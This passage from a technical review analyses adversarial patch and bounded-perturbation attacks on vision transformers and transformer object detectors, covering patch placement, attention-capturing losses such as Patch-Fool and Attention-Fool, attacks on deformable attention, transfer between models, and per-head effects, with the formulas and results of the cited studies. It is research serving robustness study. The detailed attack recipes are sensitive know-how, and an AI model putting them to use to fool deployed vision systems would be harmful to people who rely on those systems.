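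This finding also affects how to read an earlier attack. Joshi, Jagatap and Hegde (2021), in *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers*, ranked squares by the length of the gradient over their pixels,

$$S(x_b)=\sqrt{\sum_{x_i\in x_b}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|^2},$$

where *L* is the classification error and $x_b$ is the set of pixels in square *b*. They attacked the highest-ranked square in each of 300 ImageNet images. Robust accuracy fell from 88.7% to 13.6% in a vision transformer and from 85.7% to 49.5% in ResNet-101. They had no random baseline, so the experiment shows that one square is enough to do great damage, but not that the gradient found a good one. Random squares might have worked as well or better. With 300 images, the figure of 13.6% also has a standard error of 2 points, too large to reveal an effect of the size that Fu and colleagues found.

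How widely the attacker spreads the altered pixels can matter more than which square gets them. Fu and colleagues altered 0.5% of the image's pixels, about as many as one square contains, and varied how many squares those pixels could occupy. DeiT-S's robust accuracy was 7.9% when the pixels were all in one square, 1.4% when they were spread over 16 squares and 3.6% when they could be anywhere. With a tenth as many altered pixels, its robust accuracy stayed between 65% and 69% however widely they were spread.

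### The same attack at every place in the grid

In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) attacked each of the 196 squares in turn. They compared DeiT-tiny with ResNet18 and DeiT-small with ResNet50, and trained the convolutional networks with the same recipe as the vision transformers so that training differences would not distort the comparison. They used only images that both models in a pair classified correctly, and measured the percentage that each model misclassified under attack.

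Gu and colleagues published this success rate for every square. Averaging their figures over parts of the grid gives the following picture.

| Part of the grid | ResNet18 | DeiT-tiny |
|---|---|---|
| Four corner squares | 19% | 71% |
| Outermost ring, 52 squares | 32% | 64% |
| Next ring, 44 squares | 34% | 57% |
| Inner 10 by 10 squares | 46% | 61% |
| Four central squares | 56% | 66% |

Against ResNet18, the attack succeeds about three times as often with the patch in the centre of the image as in the corners. Against DeiT-tiny, it succeeds at least as often in the corners as in the centre.

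The success rates for single squares in DeiT-tiny range from 45% to 75%, but chance alone could produce most of that range. The results cover 19,600 images, or 100 per square if divided evenly, and a rate based on 100 images has a standard error of about 5 points. If every square had the same true rate of 61%, chance would spread the 196 results from about 47% to 74%. The seven-point dip between the outermost ring and the next is harder to explain by chance, because each ring combines thousands of attacks. The dip may be a real effect of position, but the experiment doesn't show what causes it.

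Gu and colleagues tested whether the pattern in ResNet18 came from where photographers put their subjects. They collected images with the main object in a corner, and ResNet18 was still most vulnerable at the centre. They also attacked DeiT-tiny on images with the object exactly in the centre, and success rates remained similar across the grid. They suggest that central pixels influence more of a convolutional network's internal values than corner pixels do, whereas in a vision transformer every square can interact with every other from the first layer.

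The centred images also indirectly test attention-guided placement. Attention tends to fall on the main object, so if it strongly predicted where an attack works, the success rate should peak in the middle of these images. Individual images could still have weak places even though the average is flat, because those places may differ from one image to the next. But *Patch-Fool* uses an attention score to choose a square separately for each image and gains only one to three points, so if such places exist, the score does not locate them well.

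Hiding part of the object also explains little of the attack's success. Gu and colleagues damaged 32 randomly chosen squares at once with ordinary corruptions, such as noise and blur, at the highest severity. DeiT-small misclassified 1.8% of the images and DeiT-tiny 6.4%, compared with 61.5% and 63.3% when a single square was adversarial.

Lovisotto and colleagues reached a similar result with fewer locations. In their main experiments they always put the patch in the top left corner, where there is rarely anything important, and still reduced ViT-B's robust accuracy to 0.1% when they optimised the pixels to draw attention as well as to cause misclassification. In a supplementary test they moved the patch to the centre and optimised it again. When they optimised only for misclassification, ResNet50's robust accuracy fell from 49.0% with the patch in the corner to 31.1% with it in the centre.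 ViT-B went from 3.1% to 2.4%, DeiT-T from 1.5% to 1.6%, and DeiT-B from 16.8% to 20.9%, which means the attack on DeiT-B worked better from the corner. Versions of ViT-B and DeiT-B that take larger images changed by about two points or less.

The vision transformers in these location tests are designs from 2020 and 2021 with learned position vectors. Newer encoders may behave differently, since some use rotary encoding or registers. The flat pattern in DeiT is therefore weak evidence about DINOv2, DINOv3 or the SigLIP family, which is trained to match images with captions.

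### Alignment with the token grid

In all of these experiments, the patch lined up exactly with one of the squares the model divides the image into, which a sticker in a real scene would almost never do.

To test how much alignment matters, Gu and colleagues optimised a patch for one square and then moved it without changing its pixels. The patch fooled DeiT-tiny on 2% to 3% of images when moved one pixel, 28% to 29% when moved 16 pixels, exactly onto the next square, and 17% to 18% when moved 32 pixels. The rates for DeiT-small followed the same pattern but were lower, at about 0.3%, 8% and 4%. Moved patches almost never fooled the two convolutional networks, whatever the distance.

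Moving the patch by one pixel changes nearly all of the 768 numbers from which the model computes the token, but moving it by exactly one square leaves them unchanged. The model then adds a different position vector to the same content, and the patch hides a different part of the photograph. One or both of these changes must explain why the patch works less well two squares away than one square away. Fu and colleagues saw a similar decline on 128 images, where patches made for the central square still worked in neighbouring squares but worked poorly in distant ones. Position therefore matters for a patch with fixed pixels, even though an attacker who can re-optimise the pixels for each location does about equally well anywhere.

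An attacker can also optimise a patch for a location that does not line up with the grid. When Gu and colleagues did this with 16 by 16 pixel patches at random locations, the success rate on DeiT-small fell from 61.5% to 47.9%. Since the success rate varies little from square to square, most of this loss probably comes from the misalignment. A randomly offset patch covers, on average, only 56% of the square it overlaps most. In the worst case, it covers a quarter of each of four squares, so the attacker does not fully control any token.

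Controlling only part of a square is still useful to an attacker. When Joshi and colleagues attacked five full squares, a vision transformer's robust accuracy fell to zero. When they attacked five blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, each at most a quarter of a square, it fell to 9.3%. It was 55.2% with blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and 71.1% with five single pixels.

A larger patch avoids much of the problem because it always covers some squares completely. Shao (2023), in *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, trained patches of three sizes to work anywhere in an image. A small network generated the patch, and the training procedure pasted it at a random location in each image and adjusted the generator based on the target model's prediction. This task is harder than the attacks above because the same patch has to produce one particular wrong label on many different images.

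| Patch size in pixels | Share of the image | Squares fully covered, depending on alignment | Success on ViT-B/16 | Success on ViT-L/16 | Success on Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 by 48 | 4.6% | 4 to 9 | 6.7% | 2.7% | 59.5% |
| 64 by 64 | 8.2% | 9 to 16 | 69.6% | 64.3% | 96.8% |
| 80 by 80 | 12.8% | 16 to 25 | 97.1% | 88.7% | 99.6% |

With the largest patch, an attacker does not need to know where the grid lies, but that patch has 25 times the area of a single square. Shao reports averages over random locations, so the experiment does not show whether some locations worked better than others.

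Swin, the easiest model to attack here, restricts attention to local windows. Gu and colleagues found Swin about as robust as convolutional networks against a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, and suggested that the windows stop a single square from dominating attention. Shao's results suggest that this protection does not extend to larger patches. Alignment may also matter less in Swin, because it first divides the image into squares of only 4 by 4 pixels, and even a misaligned patch covers many of them completely.

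### Placement that does not use attention weights

More recent attacks choose locations in other ways. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, look for a place where a patch will both work and be hard to see. For a patch with its top left corner at (*i*, *j*), they compute

$$G(i,j)=\sum_{(k,l)\,\in\,\text{patch}}\frac{J(k,l)}{\mathrm{Sens}(k,l)}$$

and choose the location with the highest value. *J* comes from Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to estimate which regions supported the correct class. *Sens* estimates how easily a person would notice a change at that pixel and is high on smooth surfaces. The formula therefore favours rough textures, such as fur or foliage, in regions that the model relies on. It does not use attention weights.

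Dutta and Zhang's patch covers 14% of the image and makes two convolutional networks and two versions of Swin give a chosen wrong answer on 99.1% to 99.6% of ImageNet images. This is little evidence for the placement rule, because an older patch attack in the same comparison, with different placement and very visible patches, succeeded on 97.9% to 100%. Almost any location seems to be good enough at this size. Patch size matters, since success on the base version of Swin fell to 72.2% when the patch covered only 2% of the image. Dutta and Zhang also varied the penalty for visible changes, the rule for updating pixels and the number of optimisation steps. These tests mainly show a trade-off between success and visibility, and do not measure what the placement rule contributes.

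Another version of the attack works without access to the target model's internals. It takes the Grad-CAM map from ResNet-50, then refines the patch with up to 12,000 queries to the target. It caused errors on 89% to 97% of images in five other convolutional networks. The queries may account for much of this success, so it is unclear how much the ResNet-50 map helped.

Dutta and Zhang found that the highest point of the Grad-CAM map after the attack lay outside the patch in 53.7% of images for ResNet-50 and 81.3% for the base version of Swin. For Swin, the peak fell inside the patch only 18.7% of the time, not much more than the 14% expected if it were equally likely to fall anywhere. The patch could therefore change the prediction without becoming the most prominent region on the map. Grad-CAM does not measure attention weights, so the patch may still have drawn attention inside the model.

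*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) reports a larger benefit from location. The benchmark contains over 100 million predictions for patches at known locations. Choosing the location with an existing segmentation model, which outlines the objects and regions in an image, raised the success rate by 8 to 13 percentage points over random or fixed placement. This held even for models trained to resist attacks. Some of the gain could come from the patch hiding parts of the object, though a small patch hides less.

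The benchmark separates a patch's appearance from its location, whereas Fu and colleagues optimised new pixels for each square they chose. This may help explain why location mattered more in the benchmark. An attacker with a ready-made patch can only choose where to put it, and so cannot make up for a poor location by tailoring the pixels.

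## Experiments that train perturbations to draw or disrupt attention

In most of the location experiments, the attacker optimised pixels only to make the model misclassify the image, and any change in attention was a by-product. Other experiments target attention explicitly by adding an attention loss, which favours perturbations that draw tokens' attention to the adversarial region or shift attention away from its normal pattern. In image classifiers, this loss makes the attack much stronger against some models but hardly helps against others. In object detectors, it can make the model miss nearly every object in the image.

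### Rewarding attention weights or attention logits

The full Patch-Fool attack also trains the perturbation to draw attention to its square. For the attention loss, Fu and colleagues reuse the score they use to choose the square, which is the total attention that the square's token receives in a layer. The optimiser tries to increase the classification error plus a small multiple of this total, summed over all layers.

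These two goals can conflict, because a pixel change that draws more attention may also make the correct answer more likely. Let *g* be the gradient of the classification error and *a* the gradient of the attention loss. When the two point in opposing directions, so that their dot product is negative, Fu and colleagues replace *a* with

$$a-\frac{a\cdot g}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g .$$

This removes the part of *a* that works against *g*. A small step along what remains draws attention without reducing the classification error.

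The attention loss helped the attack only when corrected. With one square under attack, DeiT-B's robust accuracy was 22.12% without an attention loss, 18.95% with the corrected one, and 63.46% when Fu and colleagues simply added the two terms, a failure they attribute to poor convergence. The corrected loss lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, or about 2.8 standard errors on 2,500 images, so the effect is probably real. But it is only slightly larger than the 2.6 points that DeiT-B lost when they chose the square by attention instead of at random.

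Lovisotto and colleagues reward attention logits instead, which avoids the small gradients of softmax. Their attack is called Attention-Fool. For head *h* in layer *l*, it increases the average logit between all *n* queries and the key of the attacked token $i^*$:

$$L^{hl}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}B^{hl}_{j\,i^*}.$$

Here $B^{hl}_{j\,i^*}$ is the logit of query *j* against that key. A second version uses only the logit of the class token's query. This makes sense in a classifier that predicts from the class token, since the other tokens' attention in the last layer doesn't affect the prediction. Both versions combine the scores of all heads and layers into one number and add it to the usual classification loss.

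The table gives robust accuracies on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a 16 by 16 pixel patch in the top left corner. Momentum, a standard improvement to the optimiser, averages the gradient over recent steps.

| Model | Usual loss | With attention of all tokens | With attention of class token | Usual loss, momentum | All tokens, momentum | Class token, momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 13.5% | 5.0% | 2.6% | 3.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
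| ViT-B, 384-pixel images | 31.2% | 18.0% | 13.0% | 13.2% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-T | 19.8% | 13.1% | 11.7% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeiT-B | 36.0% | 35.5% | 33.7% | 16.8% | 19.3% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B, 384-pixel images | 58.8% | 55.1% | 57.2% | 41.7% | 39.8% | 40.6% |

On ViT-B, the attention losses clearly help. The drop from 13.5% to 2.6% is about nine standard errors, and the drop from 3.1% to 0.1% is about five. On DeiT-B, the results are mixed. With momentum, drawing the attention of all tokens made the attack slightly weaker, but drawing the class token's attention improved it by 3.7 points, or 2.3 standard errors.

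Momentum alone improved the attack on ViT-B by 10.4 points, almost as much as the class-token loss did, and the attack on DeiT-B by 19.2 points, far more than any attention loss did. Attention losses may therefore help partly by making a difficult optimisation problem easier, since a better optimiser finds many of the same misclassifications without using any information about attention.

Even with the class-token loss and momentum, the attacker needs most of the square. A patch of 12 by 12 pixels, which covers 56% of it, reduced accuracy to 6.3% for ViT-B and 39.2% for DeiT-B. A patch of 8 by 8 pixels, which covers 25%, reduced accuracy only to 50.1% and 65.3%.

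### More attention does not always mean more errors

Lovisotto and colleagues also tested Patch-Fool's loss on attention weights, with the patch in the same corner and a momentum optimiser. This reduced accuracy to 17.5% for ViT-B and 52.9% for DeiT-B. The usual loss, with momentum but no attention term, reduced it further, to 3.1% and 16.8%. The two papers' results therefore conflict on whether rewarding attention weights helps the attack. Lovisotto and colleagues replaced Fu and colleagues' optimiser, which may explain the difference, since the loss is evidently sensitive to how it is optimised.

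Their own loss is also sensitive to normalization and to the choice of layer. Before computing the logits, they rescale the queries and keys in each head to an average length of 1, so that heads with large logits do not dominate the total. Without this step, adding the all-token loss left ViT-B's accuracy at 81.6% even with momentum, close to its 85.0% on unaltered images. Rewarding attention only in the second layer left accuracy at 39.1%, again much worse for the attacker than using no attention loss.

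These attacks may have failed because the optimiser did not draw attention, or because it drew attention in places where this did not change the model's answer. Lovisotto and colleagues do not report the attention weights for the failed attacks, so we cannot tell which from the accuracy figures. Either way, an attention loss works only when it is balanced carefully against the classification loss, and how well it works on one model is a poor guide to how well it will work on another.

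Attention losses also did little for attacks aimed at a particular wrong answer. When Lovisotto and colleagues added the class-token loss to the attack with momentum, the success rate rose from 42.7% to 43.6% on ViT-B and from 75.2% to 77.1% on DeiT-B. Without momentum, it fell from 30.0% to 19.5% on ViT-B. They tested only one target class, and they suggest that the two losses may need different weights in this setting. The result also fits the theory, in which capturing attention can cause some error, but causing a specific error also requires the right value vector.

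### A small patch that hides distant objects

Capture has a larger and clearer effect in DETR, the object detector that runs a transformer on the output of a convolutional network. A detector draws a box around each object and names it, and researchers score it by mean average precision, or mAP. For each category, such as dogs, they rank the detector's boxes from most to least confident. A box counts as correct only if it overlaps a real dog's box closely enough, where overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of the real dogs found so far. Average precision summarises precision over all levels of recall. On COCO, the standard collection of test photographs, researchers average the result over 80 categories and ten overlap thresholds from 0.50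 to 0.95. On a scale from 0 to 100, good detectors score between 40 and 60, and one that misses almost everything scores close to 0.

Lovisotto and colleagues attacked four versions of DETR on 100 COCO images. They put a 64-by-64-pixel patch, less than 0.64% of the image, near the top left corner and trained it to make the detector report background where there were objects. Their attention loss covered only the transformer's first layer and rewarded attention to a single token out of at least 625. They ignored any box that lay mostly under the patch, so a lower score means the patch hid objects elsewhere in the scene.

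R50 and R101 in the table are convolutional networks with 50 and 101 layers. The fine-grid versions double the resolution of the grid passed to the transformer.

| Patch trained with | R50 | R50, fine grid | R101 | R101, fine grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 53.0 | 54.3 | 54.4 | 56.7 |
| Detection loss | 34.9 | 17.7 | 31.8 | 34.7 |
| Detection and attention losses | 21.0 | 7.3 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
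| Attention loss only | 29.5 | 15.0 | 2.1 | 10.2 |
| Detection and attention losses, one token restored | 51.9 | 52.9 | 48.9 | 56.6 |
| Detection loss, one token restored | 39.0 | 17.5 | 33.4 | 35.7 |

The attention-only attack is the most informative because it was optimised only to raise the first layer's logits for one token, without using the detector's output, yet it cut DETR-R101's score from 54.4 to about 2. The effect varies between models and weakens as the patch gets smaller. With a 48 by 48 pixel patch, the attack still reduced DETR-R101's score to 12.9, but on DETR-R50 it did no better than an attack using the ordinary detection loss, and on the fine-grid version it did worse.

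For the last two rows, Lovisotto and colleagues ran the attacked image through the convolutional network, then replaced the targeted token with the one from the clean image. This restored nearly all of the lost mAP when the patch was trained with the attention loss, but very little when it was trained only with the detection loss. Training with the attention loss therefore makes a patch do almost all its damage through one token instead of spreading it over several.

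The swap is much better evidence of cause than a before-and-after attention map, but it does not isolate attention completely. Lovisotto and colleagues describe it as replacing a key, but they take the replacement from the convolutional network's feature grid, from which the transformer computes both the key and the value. The swap therefore removes the token's abnormal content along with its pull on attention. Separating the two would require restoring the key alone and leaving the adversarial value in place. Attention capture explains how one token could reach every part of the scene, but some of the harm may come from the content that token passed on.

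### Detectors in which no single token can capture everyone

Many newer detectors use deformable attention, which is sparse. Instead of comparing its query with the keys of all tokens, each token reads from only a few locations, for example four. For one head, leaving out the learned matrices, the output for query *q* is

$$\mathrm{out}_q=\sum_{k=1}^{K}A_{qk}\;x(p_q+\Delta p_{qk}),$$

where $p_q$ is the query's own place in the image, $\Delta p_{qk}$ are *K* offsets that point to the locations it reads, *x* is the content there, and the weights $A_{qk}$ sum to 1.

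*Attention Deficit is Ordered!* (Alam, Alouani and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons why the older attacks fail here. Even the most popular location receives no attention from the many queries that do not point to it, and the locations a query reads depend on its own features, so no fixed set of locations works for every query. The formula suggests a third reason, which is that the model computes both the offsets and the weights from the query alone, so there is no key for an attacker to move towards the queries. An attacker has to change the queries instead. A patch can do this at a distance because each feature from the convolutional network depends on a wide area of the image, and later attention layers spread the effect further.

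*Adversarial Attention Deficit* (Alam, Tarchoun and colleagues, 2025), the published version of this work, uses two kinds of patch. A source patch makes the offsets of as many queries as possible point towards a chosen location, and a target patch at that location misleads the detector. Altering less than 1% of the image reduced average precision on COCO to 0. The researchers trained the patches on 360 images and tested them on 40 others.

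Source and target patches work even when they are in different camera views. Alam and colleagues attacked a system that combines seven views of the same crowd. They put source patches in three views and target patches in the other four, and the system's accuracy score, which is 1 if it finds every person without false alarms, fell to 0.375. The score fell to 0 when they put both kinds of patch in all seven views.

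*Adversarial Attention Deficit* (2025) also compared patches spread evenly over the image with patches at random locations. Its supplement gives the average precision under each attack. Without an attack, average precision was about 50%.

| Attack | Evenly spread patches | Randomly placed patches |
|---|---|---|
| Older attack on ordinary attention | 40.5% | 49.0% |
| Pull offsets towards a target | 5.5% | 22.1% |
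| Push offsets away from a target | 3.2% | 12.7% |
| One kind of patch that attracts offsets and misleads the detector | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Cooperating source and target patches | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Spacing the patches evenly helps, according to Alam and colleagues, because it puts a patch within reach of every part of the image. The two layouts differ by up to 17 points for the attack that only pulls offsets, but by almost nothing for the cooperating patches. This fits the expectation from the softmax curve that location should matter most for weak attacks, although the mechanism here is different. The experiment does not test attention-guided placement.

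Pushing offsets away from a location worked at least as well as pulling them towards it. An attacker can therefore target these detectors by making tokens attend to the wrong places, without having to concentrate attention in one place.

### Bounded perturbations that scramble attention

In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) take this idea further without using a patch. They change every pixel by at most 8/255 to try to corrupt the attention of the tokens that lie on objects. They first run the detector on the clean image, find the tokens inside its confident boxes, and record those tokens' logits in the last encoder layer. From these they compute a set of corrupted logits. The optimiser then adjusts the image to bring the detector's actual logits as close as possible to the corrupted ones. This last step does not use the detector's predictions.

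They tried four kinds of corruption on all 5,000 COCO validation images. One of the two detectors in the main comparison is DINO, a descendant of DETR with deformable attention. It is unrelated to the DINOv2 and DINOv3 image encoders.

| Attention of the object tokens | DETR-R50, mAP | DINO-Swin-L, mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 42.1 | 56.8 |
| Random noise of the same size | 39.9 | 56.2 |
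| Spread evenly | 0.97 | 4.73 |
| Order reversed, so the most attended becomes the least | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| Peak moved to the least attended location, the rest flattened | 2.48 | 1.59 |
| Shuffled at random | 2.58 | 9.22 |

All four corruptions nearly disabled DETR-R50. The most effective one spread attention evenly, which is the opposite of capture. When every object token attends equally to the whole image, each receives the same average and no specific information about its surroundings. Capture has a similar effect because all tokens receive mostly the content of one token. Drawing attention to a chosen place is therefore sufficient to break some detectors, but not necessary.

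In DINO, spreading attention evenly was less effective than reversing its order. A plausible reason is that a query in deformable attention reads only the few locations it has already selected as useful, so averaging them evenly still keeps relevant information.

The same experiments support the choice of logits over weights. When Jayasundara and colleagues optimised the attention weights instead, DETR-R50 kept an mAP of 7.96 under even spreading and 7.45 under reversal, six to eight times its mAP when they optimised the logits. Attacking the last layer alone was as effective as attacking all six, while attacking any other single layer left an mAP between 2.57 and 7.36.

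It is harder to establish that corrupted attention caused the collapse. The perturbation enters through the pixels, so it changes everything the convolutional network calculates before attention begins. For example, to push all the logits towards zero, the optimiser must alter the features from which the model computes queries and keys, and those features also feed the values. The only control is random noise, which hardly affects any detector. A better control would change the features just as much while leaving attention intact, or run the attacked image with the clean image's attention weights.

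Most of the damage is possible without targeting attention. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (2025) introduced AFOG, which maximises errors in the detector's output and was the strongest earlier attack in the comparison. With the same pixel limit and number of steps, AFOG reduces mAP to 4.1 on DETR-R50 and 7.3 on DINO-Swin-L. Jayasundara and colleagues did better than AFOG on seven of eight detectors when they spread attention evenly, but sometimes only slightly. The largest detector, with over a billion parameters, kept an mAP of 11.56 under their attack and 12.2 under AFOG.

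AFOG learns a map, called "adversarial attention", of the image regions where small changes do the most damage, and concentrates the perturbation there, often on objects. It learns this map by trial on the input and does not read it from the detector's attention weights. AFOG's success therefore suggests that location matters for bounded perturbations, but it is not evidence that the model's attention weights are the best guide to location.

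These results conflict with a test by Alam and colleagues, who found that whole-image noise with a limit of 8/255 did not lower a deformable detector's average precision. Even at 64/255, precision fell only from 50.0% to 46.9%. They applied the limits to rescaled pixel values, which makes them stricter than they look, but 64/255 still allows changes of about 14/255 on the ordinary scale. Their noise was probably either poorly optimised or, like their patches, had to work on many images at once, whereas Jayasundara and colleagues optimised a new perturbation for each image. Deformable attention does not seem to protect a detector against perturbations optimised for each image.

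### Attacks that have to work on another model

In all the successful attacks above, the attacker could read the target model's internal values. A black-box attacker can't, so they have to optimise the image on a public model, called a surrogate. It is less clear whether targeting attention helps in this setting, and the best-known result seems to be evidence against it.

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, found that attacks transfer better when the attention gradient is left out. When computing how the error depends on the pixels, they treated the attention weights as constants, which removes the *dA* term from the product rule. They optimised bounded perturbations for 2,000 images on ViT-B and tested them on other vision transformers. Leaving out the attention gradient raised the success rate from 29.92% to 42.47%. Another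 table in the paper gives 26.97% for what appears to be the same baseline, which would make the gain larger. The success rate fell as they blocked the attention gradient in fewer layers.

This can happen even though the gradient through the attention weights is typically weak, because that gradient is stronger for some tokens and in the last layers, and small differences can add up over twelve layers. Wei and colleagues also used an optimiser that follows only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, so a weak contribution can determine the direction of the change wherever the stronger contribution is close to zero.

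Their explanation is that attention patterns are specific to each model, so a perturbation that exploits how the surrogate weighs its tokens may not work against a model that weighs them differently. Another of their comparisons supports this. An older attack designed to change the surrogate's Grad-CAM map fooled the other vision transformers on only 1% to 4% of images, while a basic attack without this goal fooled them on 20% to 35%. Wei and colleagues say that the decisive regions vary a great deal between vision transformers. This makes it harder for an attacker to use a map from another model, though Grad-CAM maps are not the same as attention weights.

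Newer work finds some benefit in targeting attention. Zheng, Li and Liu (2026), in *Manipulating the Mind's Eye*, present an attack called A-SAGE, which spreads the surrogate's attention as evenly as it can. It does so by raising the entropy of each token's attention,

$$H_i=-\sum_j A_{ij}\log_2 A_{ij}.$$

The entropy is 0 if all of a token's attention goes to one place and about 7.6 if it is spread evenly over 197 tokens. A-SAGE's other two parts are a strengthened classification loss and a loss that distorts the heatmap a user might use to try to explain the model's answer.

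With a version of DeiT as the surrogate, attacks using only the classification loss succeeded in 75.97% of attempts against vision transformers. Spreading attention raised the success rate to 79.92%, and adding the heatmap loss raised it to 83.01%. These averages appear to include the surrogate, on which the full attack always succeeded, so true transfer rates are somewhat lower. Against convolutional networks, spreading attention raised the success rate from 30.62% to 36.50%.

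In the same tests, the method of Wei and colleagues averaged about 49% on the eight vision transformers. A-SAGE led it by about 34 points, but most of that lead did not come from attacking attention, since about 27 points were already there with the classification loss alone. With ViT-B as the surrogate, however, the method that ignores attention gradients beat A-SAGE on ten of eleven other models. Zheng and colleagues suggest that ViT-B's attention is already more diffuse, so their attack has less to gain.

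The two findings are compatible. Wei and colleagues remove the attention gradient of the classification loss, which reflects how the particular surrogate weights its tokens. A-SAGE adds a gradient meant to flatten the attention pattern, whatever that pattern is. Both changes could make a perturbation less dependent on how the surrogate distributes attention. An attack could in principle combine them, but the ablation in A-SAGE does not test this.

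Jayasundara and colleagues also report that their attack on attention transferred better between detectors than AFOG did. Perturbations optimised on DETR-R50 reduced a version of DINO from 49.2 to 12.19 mAP, compared with 17.81 for AFOG. The advantage was smaller from DINO to DETR-R50, at 12.35 mAP compared with 13.20. Both detectors start with the same type of convolutional network, so some of the transfer may come from that shared part and have little to do with attention.

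All of these transferable attacks disrupt attention or ignore it. The little evidence available on how well attacks that draw attention to one place transfer is discouraging. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, Patch-Fool with ViT-B as the surrogate fooled seven other vision transformers on an average of 26% of images, compared with 41% for an ordinary momentum attack with no attention loss. However, Fu and colleagues designed Patch-Fool to alter a single square of the image using a model whose internals the attacker can access, so transfer to other models is not the setting that suits it best.

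## Measurements of individual attention heads

Experiments on single heads show that a few heads can carry a misleading signal to a vision transformer's output. Models with more heads do not seem to be easier to attack, although there is a reason they could be. Each head has its own attention weights, so each gives one region a separate route to influence the rest of the image, and an attacker may need to capture only some of these routes.

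### How one captured head reaches the output

Each of the base model's twelve heads has its own 64 rows, $W_O^h$, of the learned matrix $W_O$ that combines their outputs. The output of the attention step is therefore a sum with one term per head:

$$\mathrm{out}(X)=\sum_{h=1}^{12}\mathrm{head}_h(X)\,W_O^h .$$

If an adversarial token *a* receives nearly all the attention in head *h*, the head's output for every token is close to the adversarial token's value vector, $v_a^h$. The head therefore adds nearly the same vector, $v_a^hW_O^h$, to all 197 tokens. The other eleven heads in that layer still pass on information from the rest of the image. The harm depends on the shared vector's length and direction relative to the other heads' contributions and what each token already contains.

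In the next layer, all twelve heads compute their queries, keys and values from the altered tokens, so the effect can spread. A shared vector also moves the tokens off-centre, one of the conditions that make capture easier in the analysis by Lovisotto and colleagues. One captured head could therefore help an attacker capture others in later layers, though their experiments do not test this.

### What an averaged map hides

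Suppose a token gets 99% of the attention in one head and 0.5%, about an even share, in each of the other eleven. Its average is

$$\frac{0.99+11\times 0.005}{12}\approx 8.7\% .$$

Averaged over all 144 heads in the model, with an even share everywhere else, it is only 1.2%.

Real attention maps are uneven, so a token with an average of 8.7% would not necessarily stand out as it would on a flat map. A harmless token that gets 20% of the attention in five heads and an even share in the other seven averages 8.6%, which would look almost the same on the map. A detector that flagged only tokens averaging at least 50% would miss an attacker who had completely taken over five of the twelve heads, since the average would be only about 42%. Checking the largest weight in any head would avoid this problem but would also flag natural attention sinks, so a useful detector needs a baseline for each head.

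Averaging can also mislead in the opposite direction, because the averaged map may look evenly spread when each head focuses sharply on a different region. To corrupt a detector's attention, Jayasundara and colleagues therefore compute their loss separately for each head, so that the attack has to change every head, not only the average.

The same problem affects attention-guided placement. The Patch-Fool score sums attention over heads, which ranks squares the same way an average would. A square that dominates one influential head can therefore rank below a square that gets moderate attention in many heads. This may be one reason choosing squares by attention helped so little. However, ranking them by their largest weight in any head would tend to select sinks.

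Attention maps from only one layer can miss an attack, even if there is a separate map for every head. Lovisotto and colleagues found that some adversarial patches caused misclassification even though they barely changed attention in the last layer.

### How attacks combine heads

Lovisotto and colleagues point out that fooling one head may not be enough, and that an attacker does not know in advance which head is most vulnerable. Their attack therefore scores every head and combines the scores into one number. For this they use a smooth maximum,

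$$\mathrm{smax}(L^1,\dots,L^H)=\log\sum_{h=1}^{H}e^{L^h},$$

where $L^h$ is the average logit between all queries and the adversarial key in head *h*. A mean gives every head equal weight, and could favour small changes in many heads over the capture of a few. A hard maximum counts only the head with the highest score at each step. The smooth maximum lies between them. If one of twelve heads scores 3 and the others score 0, it gives the leading head 65% of the weight in the gradient, compared with 8% for a mean and 100% for a hard maximum.

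They compared these choices on 1,000 images, combining first over heads and then over layers. The table gives robust accuracies for attacks with momentum, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks.

| Over heads | Over layers | ViT-B | ViT-B, 384-pixel images | DeiT-B | DeiT-B, 384-pixel images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth maximum | Smooth maximum | 0.1% | 2.5% | 19.3% | 39.8% |
| Mean | Smooth maximum | 0.2% | 2.7% | 17.8% | 40.6% |
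| Hard maximum | Smooth maximum | 3.3% | 5.8% | 36.6% | 45.9% |
| Mean | Mean | 0.1% | 3.5% | 17.5% | 39.6% |
| Hard maximum | Hard maximum | 45.5% | 59.7% | 58.5% | 58.8% |
| No attention loss | No attention loss | 3.1% | 13.2% | 16.8% | 41.7% |

Focusing on one head at a time usually weakened the attack. With a hard maximum over heads and a smooth maximum over layers, the attention loss helped on only one of these four models, and on DeiT-B it left accuracy 20 points higher than an attack without it. This suggests that capturing a single head is not generally enough in these classifiers. The evidence is indirect because the head whose logits are easiest to raise may not be the one that most affects the answer, and the optimiser may keep switching between heads.

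The mean and the smooth maximum worked about equally well. Lovisotto and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the model normalises the inputs to attention, which makes heads and layers behave more alike. Their own rescaling of queries and keys to an average length of 1 probably contributes too. With 64 numbers per head, the average logit of an adversarial key of average length then lies between $-1/8$ and $1/8$. The smooth maximum would therefore give the highest-scoring head at most $e^{0.25}\approx 1.28$ times the weight of the lowest, which makes it almost a mean. The two would differ much only if the attack made the key much longer than average.

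The attack on the detector DETR used a hard maximum over heads in the first layer, and the patch still made some versions of DETR miss almost every object. Targeting one head at a time can therefore work well on this model, although the scores do not measure how many heads ended up attending to the patch.

Lovisotto and colleagues also attacked individual layers, but not individual heads. Attacking the first layer worked best on ViT-B, reducing accuracy to 0.0%, while attacking the eighth worked best on DeiT-B, reducing it to 18.4%. They found no common pattern across models, so an attacker could not easily tell in advance which layer to choose.

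### How similar the heads are

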